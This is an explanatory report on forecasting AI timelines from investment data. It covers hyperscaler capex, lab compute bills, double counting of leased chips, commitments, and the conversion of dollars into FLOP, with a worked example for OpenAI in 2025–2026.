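# Using AI Investment to Forecast AI Timelines: Money, Compute Spending and Talent as Indicators of Progress

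## Why spending might foretell AI progress

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do it. Some forecasters survey researchers, pool the predictions of large crowds, or extend the trend in test scores. Others start from the inputs to AI development, which are the money companies raise and spend, the computing hardware they buy and the researchers they hire. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that forecasts based on computing power have the advantage of resting on measurable quantities, such as dollars and chips. But they warn that modest changes to the assumptions of one influential forecast of this kind can move its date by decades.

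### The chain from money to capability

An AI company spends money on chips, on the power and buildings to run them, and on people. Its researchers use the chips to run experiments, from which they learn how to build the next model, and then to train it. If this works, the new model can do more than the last one. A forecaster who uses spending to predict when AI will reach a given capability has to estimate how each of these steps affects the next, so an error at any step carries through to the predicted date.

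Two kinds of company do most of the spending. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, usually Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle; they build data centers and rent out much of the capacity, often to the labs. Their spending on long-lived assets of this sort is capital expenditure, or capex. Much of it goes on compute, the computing power used for AI. Forecasters count a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. They count the work the hardware does in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Price-performance, the amount of compute one dollar buys, connects the money to the work:

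compute (FLOP) = dollars spent on compute × FLOP per dollar

A company can put the same chips to different uses. Training compute produces a model, experimental compute goes into research trials, and inference compute runs finished models, mostly for customers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and say that research and development takes the bulk of AI companies' compute spending. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) turns this part of the chain into an equation:

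pace of capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is all installed compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is research productivity with help from models of capability F. The paper sets the exponent ε at 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. If that is roughly right, treating a fourfold rise in spending as a fourfold speed-up overstates the pace by a factor of two. The share x can also fall while K grows, for instance when the new chips are used to meet customers' demand for inference.

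Bengio and colleagues name compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs to AI progress. For the most compute-intensive models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given performance, which researchers achieve by finding better model designs and training methods. Bengio and colleagues put this efficiency gain at two- to sixfold a year. Their example is GPT-5, which does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a base year. A run with five times the compute and methods three times as efficient therefore has fifteen times the effective compute, but hardware spending reflects only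 the fivefold increase in compute.

More compute measurably improves language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. (Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale.) Scaling laws describe how this loss changes with the compute, data and model size used in training. In the simplest form, loss L falls as a power of training compute C, so that L = k·C^(−α), where researchers fit k and α to past runs. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−α). If α is 0.05, for example, a doubling lowers the loss by about 3%. A tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. Bengio and colleagues report that the relation between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They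 add that it is an empirical regularity, which may break down beyond the range of past experience.

Customers pay for useful abilities, and the step from lower loss to those abilities is less certain. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks also follows a simple power law in the training budget, provided that the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. However, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as scaling laws implied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Going by OpenAI's own figures, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little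 difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Both of these also require compute, and therefore money, but the classic scaling law does not cover them.

### Why money might move first

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before what it is used to predict. To serve as one, AI spending should have a real connection to progress, come before it, and be visible to outsiders.

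Spending might foretell AI progress because it helps cause it. Bengio and colleagues expect that if investment dried up, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially and gains would depend more on algorithms. Algorithmic progress may also depend on money. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that better algorithms have mattered about as much as better hardware in chess engines and in programs for logic and optimization problems. This could be because some methods only start to work once hardware is fast enough, and because the search for good methods takes a great many trials. Epoch AI calls its conclusion speculative.

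Data from 2026 make the causal link harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's pretraining loss and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. Under the power law above, steady growth in compute lowers the loss by a steady percentage each year. The faster decline therefore requires a burst of compute per run, better methods, or both, and loss figures alone are not enough to tell which. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

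Spending also comes early. Data centers take time to build, so companies commit money months or years before the models it pays for exist. Bengio and colleagues cite, among other plans, Meta's to spend $65 billion on infrastructure and OpenAI's to spend $500 billion. Such plans are public before anyone can test the models, but they are weaker evidence than actual spending. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut back sharply if the investments fail to bring in revenue, in which case the plans would have pointed to models that were never built.

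Spending is visible partly because listed companies, including all five hyperscalers, must publish audited annual accounts that report capex on its own line. Some labs have also left records of their spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compiles OpenAI's spending on research compute since 2018, partly from its Form 990s, the annual returns that American nonprofits file with the IRS.

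Labs are much less open about how they build their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that they rarely share loss data. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 and conceded that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's curve on December 4. The two disclosures somewhat weaken the secrecy argument, but they cover models the labs have already trained, whereas capex bears on future models.

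A lab's accounts do not show how it divides its compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that the largest training runs had probably already passed 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who estimates the training compute of a lab's best model by dividing the lab's whole budget by the price of compute will overestimate it.

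### Money as an input and money as evidence

So far, this report has treated investment as an input that buys the chips used to build models, whatever the spender believes. Investment can also be evidence of future progress, because a company that puts tens of billions of dollars into data centers presumably expects a return, and its managers may know things about coming models that outsiders do not. Sarma and colleagues treat these two roles separately. They project compute forward as a physical quantity, and they discuss the investment behavior of large technology firms as an implicit forecast, which they call the "Market Weight Signal".

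Spending can supply the inputs for AI progress without indicating that progress is coming, and vice versa. A firm that builds a data center only because it fears falling behind a rival gets the same chips as one that is convinced breakthroughs are imminent, but its purchase is weak evidence of what is coming. When an investor buys shares in a lab from one of its employees at a very high price, the price reflects what the investor believes, but the money goes to the employee and buys no compute.

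Spending both buys compute and signals what the industry expects, and confusing these two roles leads to double counting. A forecaster might project compute from capital spending, estimate that some milestone will arrive in 2032, and then move the date earlier because such heavy spending shows that the industry expects success. The second step is legitimate only if the spenders know something that the projection leaves out. They may not. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms with the largest investments often also make the boldest claims about timelines, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other.

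### OpenAI's 2018 measurement

Much of the current practice goes back to May 16, 2018, when OpenAI published *AI and compute*, an estimate of how much compute had gone into well-known AI systems since 2012. OpenAI gave a practical reason for measuring compute: it is unusually easy to quantify, while algorithms and data are hard to track. OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the world's chips or the largest data center, and thought this measure was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were.

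They had two ways of doing it. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations per training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Elsewhere they worked from hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, and OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs). For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, the hardware method gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and direct counting gave 0.0054. (A petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 operations.) OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when compute grows by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

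The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Better chips explained part of the growth, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs at the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI saw room for several more years of growth before cost set a limit.

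A later addition to the post extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012. The well-known booms and busts in AI investment hardly show in this trend. One reason, given in a footnote, is that the count left out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted substantial investment in that period. Because this money didn't go into training compute, a forecaster who followed total investment would have misjudged the compute.

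The 3.4-month trend did not last. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked what would follow if the trend continued. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, posted about three years after OpenAI's analysis, argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. Lohn and Musser, in *AI and Compute*, judged that such growth could not go on for long, partly because training is expensive. They estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 starting point. That is only about double the figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas the old trend would have produced more than a hundredfold increase. OpenAI's way of measuring is still in use, and compute has kept growing. The fivefold yearly rate that Bengio and colleagues report is equivalent to a doubling about every five months.

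The forecaster first chooses a spending figure, converts it into compute, and counts the researchers who will use that compute. The forecaster then projects these inputs forward and estimates when limits on money, power or chips will slow their growth. To get a date, the forecaster can either estimate when spending will buy enough compute for a given level of ability or convert the growth of compute into a rate of progress. The forecaster then uses investment as separate evidence of what investors expect, and finally checks the result against the measured abilities of AI systems.

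## Choosing which spending figure to track

"AI spending" is a loose term. It can mean the roughly $500 million that a frontier training run costs, or the more than $700 billion that four hyperscalers together expect to invest in 2026. The hyperscalers' figure is over a thousand times larger, and it includes buildings, warehouses and chips that no frontier lab will use. Forecasters mostly choose among seven series:

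| Series | What it counts | Who publishes it | How late it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding | Money that investors pay for new shares in private AI companies | The companies, and data firms that track deals | Days or weeks after a deal | Debt, revenue, the money Google and Meta give their own labs, and whether the company has spent anything yet |
| Company valuations | The latest share price times the number of shares | Stock exchanges; for private companies, the parties to a funding round | At once for listed companies, only at each round for private ones | Any actual flow of cash |
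| Hyperscaler capex | Spending on chips, data centers and other long-lived assets | The companies, in quarterly accounts | Four to five weeks after the quarter ends | Who uses the chips, and equipment that other firms own and lease out |
| Announced commitments | Payments that companies promise or plan to make | The companies, in press releases and filings | Years before the spending | The timing, and whether the spending happens |
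| A lab's total compute bill | What the lab pays to rent or run chips | Anthropic, in its stock-market filing; for other labs, mostly the press | About five weeks for Anthropic, often months for others | What the lab does with the chips |
| The research share of that bill | The part that goes on experiments and training | The press and outside analysts, now and then | Months, sometimes more than a year | The split between experiments and final training runs |
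| The cost of one training run | Chip time for a single final run | Outside analysts, rarely the lab | Usually after the model's release | Experiments, failed runs and salaries |

Announced commitments are the earliest spending figures available, but they are only indirectly related to the chips that researchers use. The cost of a training run is the spending figure most directly tied to a model, though outsiders learn it late, if at all.

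### Current figures

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, which leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, but such forecasts change. In February they expected to spend around $650 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*. Most recently, Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

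Capex also covers more than AI chips. Google said that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers that may last for decades. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that hyperscalers spend some of their money on maintaining existing systems or on securing future capacity through data center leases and power contracts. Higher prices for components, especially memory, also account for part of any increase in capex.

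The labs' own compute bills are much smaller. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of about $40 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

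Anthropic's number is unusually good because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its registration statement, or S-1, contains quarterly accounts. Before Anthropic published the S-1 in October 2026, outsiders had to piece together its finances from press reports and other companies' disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found 999 regulatory filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, none of them written by Anthropic.

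When spending is growing quickly, only figures for the same period are comparable. Anthropic's $40 billion is one quarter's spending multiplied by four, while OpenAI's $50 billion is its plan for calendar year 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, a little over half of what OpenAI planned.

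A lab's losses are an even worse guide, because they can include large charges that aren't spending on chips. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, more than its revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that most of this loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of the company's convertible notes, a form of debt that lenders can exchange for shares.

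Tracking only venture funding would similarly have overstated how much of investors' money Anthropic had used and missed the revenue that was paying for its compute. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, its first above OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Yet Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the new money did not immediately give it more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion of it. Its customers paid it about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while its compute bill was roughly $19 billion.

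### Counting the same chips twice

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, Amazon records the purchase as capex and Anthropic records the rent as a cost. The economist Brad DeLong writes in a newsletter post that, for models sold through Amazon's cloud, much of the capital spending appears on Amazon's books while Anthropic books most of the revenue. Adding the labs' compute bills to hyperscaler capex therefore counts many chips twice. The two figures also differ in timing, because a buyer reports the whole price of a chip around the time of purchase, while a tenant pays for it over several years.

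Sometimes a new contract gives a lab more compute without adding any chips to the world's supply. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of its larger neighbor, Colossus 2. It is renting them from xAI, a rival lab that now belongs to SpaceX and had been using the chips itself.

A forecaster can avoid this by adding up either owners or users and never mixing them:

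world AI compute = sum of what each owner holds = sum of what each user runs

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capex is therefore a fair measure of total compute spending, though it leaves out a growing amount of equipment that special-purpose companies buy and lease out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such company, AI XPV Platform, which has secured $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Meta has a similar arrangement for data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion. It is providing 20% of the money and will start leasing the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana one in 2029.

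### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some AI investment returns to the investor as revenue, so adding different spending figures together can count the same money more than once. Of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, $15 billion came from hyperscalers, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic also rents computers from hyperscalers. Suppose that Anthropic spends Amazon's $5 billion on renting Amazon's computers, and that Amazon uses the rent to buy more chips. The same $5 billion then appears in venture funding, in Anthropic's compute bill and in Amazon's capex. Adding the three would give $15 billion of AI investment, although the only new hardware was $5 billion worth of chips.

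Suppliers also use their own credit to back these deals. Broadcom, which sells the TPU systems, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of AI XPV's debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support to the data centers that will house the systems. In October, Anthropic arranged a further $63 billion chip lease, and Broadcom again agreed to cover any losses from a default.

Supplier financing matters little for a projection of physical compute, as long as the forecaster counts each chip once, because it doesn't affect how fast a chip runs. It matters more for judging how long the spending can last. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on a large, Broadcom-backed portion of AI XPV's debt, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not back and that AI XPV repays last. So some investors will risk lending against Anthropic's future for higher interest, but it is unclear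 how many would do so without a supplier's guarantee. If Anthropic ran into trouble, its suppliers would lose money and a customer at the same time.

### Promises that run for decades

Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the commitments run over about two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, they come to about $45 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's current bill of $9.9 billion a quarter, or about $40 billion a year. The payments will not be even, and a good deal of the money probably falls due early, since some of the leases last only five years. Without a schedule of payments by year, the total is of little use for forecasting.

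The total also depends on what one includes. Headlines about Anthropic's first filing, a week earlier, gave a figure of up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), while Mowshowitz read the same document as showing roughly $800 billion. The later figure of $895.4 billion leaves out another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The contracts also vary in how firm they are, and the ones with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

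Commitments overlap in the same way that rent and capex do. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Google reports $924 billion of its own future purchase commitments, some of which will presumably pay for the capacity Anthropic has reserved.

### Definitions of capex and revenue

A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat much like buying an asset on credit. The company doesn't pay the full price of its servers up front, so its cash capex leaves out servers that are running in its data centers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that only some companies include finance leases in the capex they announce to investors. To get a consistent series, Epoch AI used regulatory filings to add new finance leases to cash spending for every company.

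The choice of measure can change the total substantially. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is nearly $500 billion for five hyperscalers, while Bloomberg's, quoted by Axios, is $359 billion for four. Part of the gap comes from Oracle, the fifth company, and much of the rest probably comes from finance leases. If a forecast used Bloomberg's figure for 2025 and Epoch AI's for 2026, part of the growth would come from the change in definition.

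A forecaster who cannot see a lab's compute bill may try to estimate it from revenue, but revenue figures can be misleading. When a lab sells its models through a cloud company, it can book the full price the customer pays (gross revenue) or only the part it keeps (net revenue). Until April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a $100 sale there was $100 gross and $20 net.

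In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $70 billion. Axios corrected this in October, reporting in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's accounts do, and that annualized revenue was about $50 billion on OpenAI's usual basis. There was already reason to doubt the $70 billion figure, because *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) had put annualized revenue at a little over $40 billion in late August. Reaching $70 billion would have required growth of roughly 70% in about a month.

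The error would have distorted an estimate of compute spending. Anthropic's compute bill was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. Applying that ratio to OpenAI gives about $41 billion a year using gross revenue and $29 billion using net revenue. Gross revenue is the right match because Anthropic's revenue figure is also gross. The estimate is still rough, since Anthropic's ratio was 48% a quarter earlier.

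### How much of the total belongs to frontier labs

The best-known labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier developers was using at the end of 2025, on owned or rented chips. The last column shows each estimate as a share of 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's reference figure for the chips then in operation worldwide.

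| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

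Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total. That total is uncertain because new chips take time to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. The 38% assumes that installation takes three months, so that about 16 million were running. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share was around half. The 6.1 million leaves out chips on which cloud companies run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

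The rest goes to less prominent developers of language models, to companies running models whose weights anyone can download, and to AI for images, biology and other uses. Even at Google and Meta, much of the compute isn't used for frontier models. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. At Meta, roughly half went to the systems that choose which posts and ads people see, according to outside estimates for mid-2025.

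Hyperscaler capex has understated growth at the leading labs because the labs' share of the total has been rising. If their share were constant, both would grow at the same rate, and the difference between them would matter less. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. The four largest spenders expect their capex to about double in 2026, while OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending. This gap in growth rates cannot last long, since a lab's share has a ceiling.

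Spending and hardware can also give different impressions of how one lab compares with another. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, but according to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic ended the year with 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, over 70% of OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have climbed late in the year. An annual bill covers all twelve months, so it is a poor measure of how many chips a fast-growing lab has in December.

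### What a lab does with its compute

The part of a lab's bill that goes on serving customers does little to produce the next model. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference. Half of its $16 billion bill would be $8 billion. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and other research, with final training runs taking the smaller part. The amount left for final runs is:

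cost of final runs = total compute bill × R&D share × share of R&D compute in final runs

If the 2024 pattern still held in 2025, OpenAI's final training runs that year cost less than $4 billion in total, under a quarter of the bill.

Epoch AI has also estimated how Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was split between R&D and inference. It counted the company's training spending, $4.1 billion according to press reports, as R&D compute. It then estimated inference from Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which put the cost of serving customers at 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. R&D therefore made up about 60% of the $6.8 billion total. Epoch AI calls the estimates somewhat speculative, but the total is consistent with a separate report that Anthropic's compute spending was just over 40% of OpenAI's.

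The R&D share of compute spending varies between companies and over time. Two Chinese developers with little revenue, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 79% and 95% of their compute money on R&D in parts of 2025. Downing reports that most of Anthropic's bill in the first half of 2026 still went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, even though it had gained many customers. A forecaster who assumes a fixed share can badly misestimate R&D spending. If a lab's total bill triples while its R&D share falls from 60% to 40%, its R&D spending only doubles.

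It would help to have better data on how labs divide their R&D spending among staff, data, experimental compute and inference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this division as one of the biggest unknowns in modeling AI progress. The list includes inference because labs now use their own models to do research. A chip running a finished model may be serving a customer or helping to build the next model, and a lab's accounts may not distinguish the two.

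### Matching the series to the question

A workable rule is to track the spending series closest to the compute in question, and to use series that are available earlier but less closely tied to compute only to extend it forward. The best series for forecasting the size of the largest training run is the cost of single runs or, if that is unavailable, a lab's R&D compute spending with an allowance for experiments. Total R&D compute spending is the better series for forecasting the pace of research. Estimating how many AI systems the world could run at once requires the global stock of chips, and hyperscaler capex is a reasonable guide to how fast that stock is growing. Spending commitments can extend any of these forecasts by a few years if the forecaster knows how much falls due each year and discounts what a company could cancel. Funding rounds and valuations are better used to gauge what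 investors believe, since a lab's valuation can double without the lab adding any chips.

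## Converting dollars into compute

After choosing a spending series, a forecaster estimates how much compute the money buys. Compute per dollar changes over time because chips improve every year, but rents and component prices can rise fast enough to cancel the improvement.

### Rented and bought hardware

For rented chips the conversion takes two steps:

chip-hours = dollars ÷ price per chip-hour

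FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is in FLOP per second, so each chip-hour counts as 3,600 seconds, and utilization is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the same formula in reverse to estimate the cost of training runs of known size. It assumes a rent of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour and a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining. At $2 and 30%, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $190 million. The cost is $120 million with the lowest rent and highest utilization, and $560 million with the highest rent and lowest utilization, so it is uncertain by a factor of almost five even when the size of the run is known.

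Epoch AI assumes a utilization of only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the run generating text, which uses less of the chips' capacity than training does. A lab that moves money from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore gets fewer FLOP per dollar.

Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed but uses the 16-bit speed to price training runs. Either is fine, but mixing them causes a twofold error.

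For chips that a company buys, the forecaster has to spread the purchase price over the chip's life:

cost per chip-hour = (purchase price ÷ years of life + yearly running costs) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours in use)

Epoch AI found that sellers list H100 servers at around $35,000 per chip and that AI chips probably last three to six years. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, which costs roughly $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip is busy for 90% of the 8,760 hours in a year, each hour of use costs $0.87 over a six-year life and $1.61 over a three-year life. These figures exclude the building, staff and interest. If the chip is busy only 60% of the time, each hour of use costs 50% more. The share of time a chip is busy is separate from its utilization, which measures how fast it works while busy.

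Only part of a hyperscaler's capex goes to AI servers, so converting capex into compute requires the extra step of estimating that share. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, puts it at 33% for Amazon and 55% for Microsoft in 2024. It also estimates that Microsoft spent $39,000 on servers for each H100e it gained that year, while Google spent $22,000 because it has its own TPUs. Converting both companies' budgets at one price would miss this difference.

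### Stocks, flows and the wait for installation

Capex pays for new chips, which are a yearly flow. A rental bill pays for the use of chips that already exist, which are a stock. The two are related by simple bookkeeping:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired

Annual sales of compute and the total stock can grow at quite different rates. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers sold 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and that the world's stock, counting every chip ever sold, tripled to about 20 million H100e. These figures imply sales of roughly 13 million H100e in 2025, 5 million in 2024 and under 2 million in all earlier years combined. Old chips make up so little of the total that retirements hardly matter yet.

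The stock would also keep growing if spending leveled off. Another 13 million H100e in 2026 would raise it by two-thirds, and another 13 million in 2027 would raise it by 40%. A forecaster who assumes that flat capex means flat compute would greatly underestimate the stock for several years.

New chips take time to come into use. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a firm that builds it into servers. The servers must then be installed in a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed an installation time of about three months in 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. When sales are growing fast, even a short lag leaves much of the stock idle. Epoch AI estimates that 68% of the chips Meta owned at the end of 2024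 were running, with a range of 47–84%.

The lag also varies. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months. Using a single typical lag can mislead when some chips sit idle much longer than others. Suppose that two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running immediately. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would put the working stock at the end of 2025 at about 7 million H100e, the number sold by the end of 2024. The true figure would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold in 2025 would already be running.

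### A worked example: OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100e. The bill covers the chips in use across the whole year, so the forecaster needs the average fleet. Using the December fleet would give a price of $1.07 per H100e-hour, and using the January fleet would give $4.57. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, then:

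average fleet = (1.7 − 0.4) ÷ ln(1.7 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.90 million H100e

Over the year's 8,760 hours, that makes 7.9 billion H100e-hours at about $2.03 each. If OpenAI instead added the same number of chips every month, the average was 1.05 million and the price $1.74. Both prices are close to market rents at the time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and Epoch AI puts H100 rents in the low $2s an hour during 2024.

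For the yearly FLOP, take the 16-bit speed and a utilization of 30%:

7.9 billion × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 17 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4 in one of the largest known training runs. The true total is probably lower, because about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers, and inference usually has lower utilization than training.

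OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, just over three times its 2025 bill. The table converts this into compute under four price assumptions, again with steady growth through the year and 30% utilization.

| Price per H100e-hour in 2026 | Average fleet | FLOP in the year | Growth in FLOP over 2025 | Fleet in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, $2.03 | 2.8 million H100e | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.1× | 4.3 million H100e |
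| 30% higher, $2.64 | 2.2 million | 2.0 × 10^28 | 2.4× | 2.7 million |
| 30% higher for added chips only | 2.6 million | 2.4 × 10^28 | 2.8× | 3.7 million |
| Lower, $1.56, as 30% more compute per dollar | 3.7 million | 3.4 × 10^28 | 4.1× | 6.7 million |

A 30% price rise cuts the year's compute by 23%, from 2.6 × 10^28 to 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP. It cuts the December fleet by more, from 4.3 million to 2.7 million H100e, because OpenAI would still be paying for the 1.7 million it began with, leaving less for expansion. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the leading labs' compute to roughly quadruple over the year. Only the last row, in which better chips lower the price, comes close to that.

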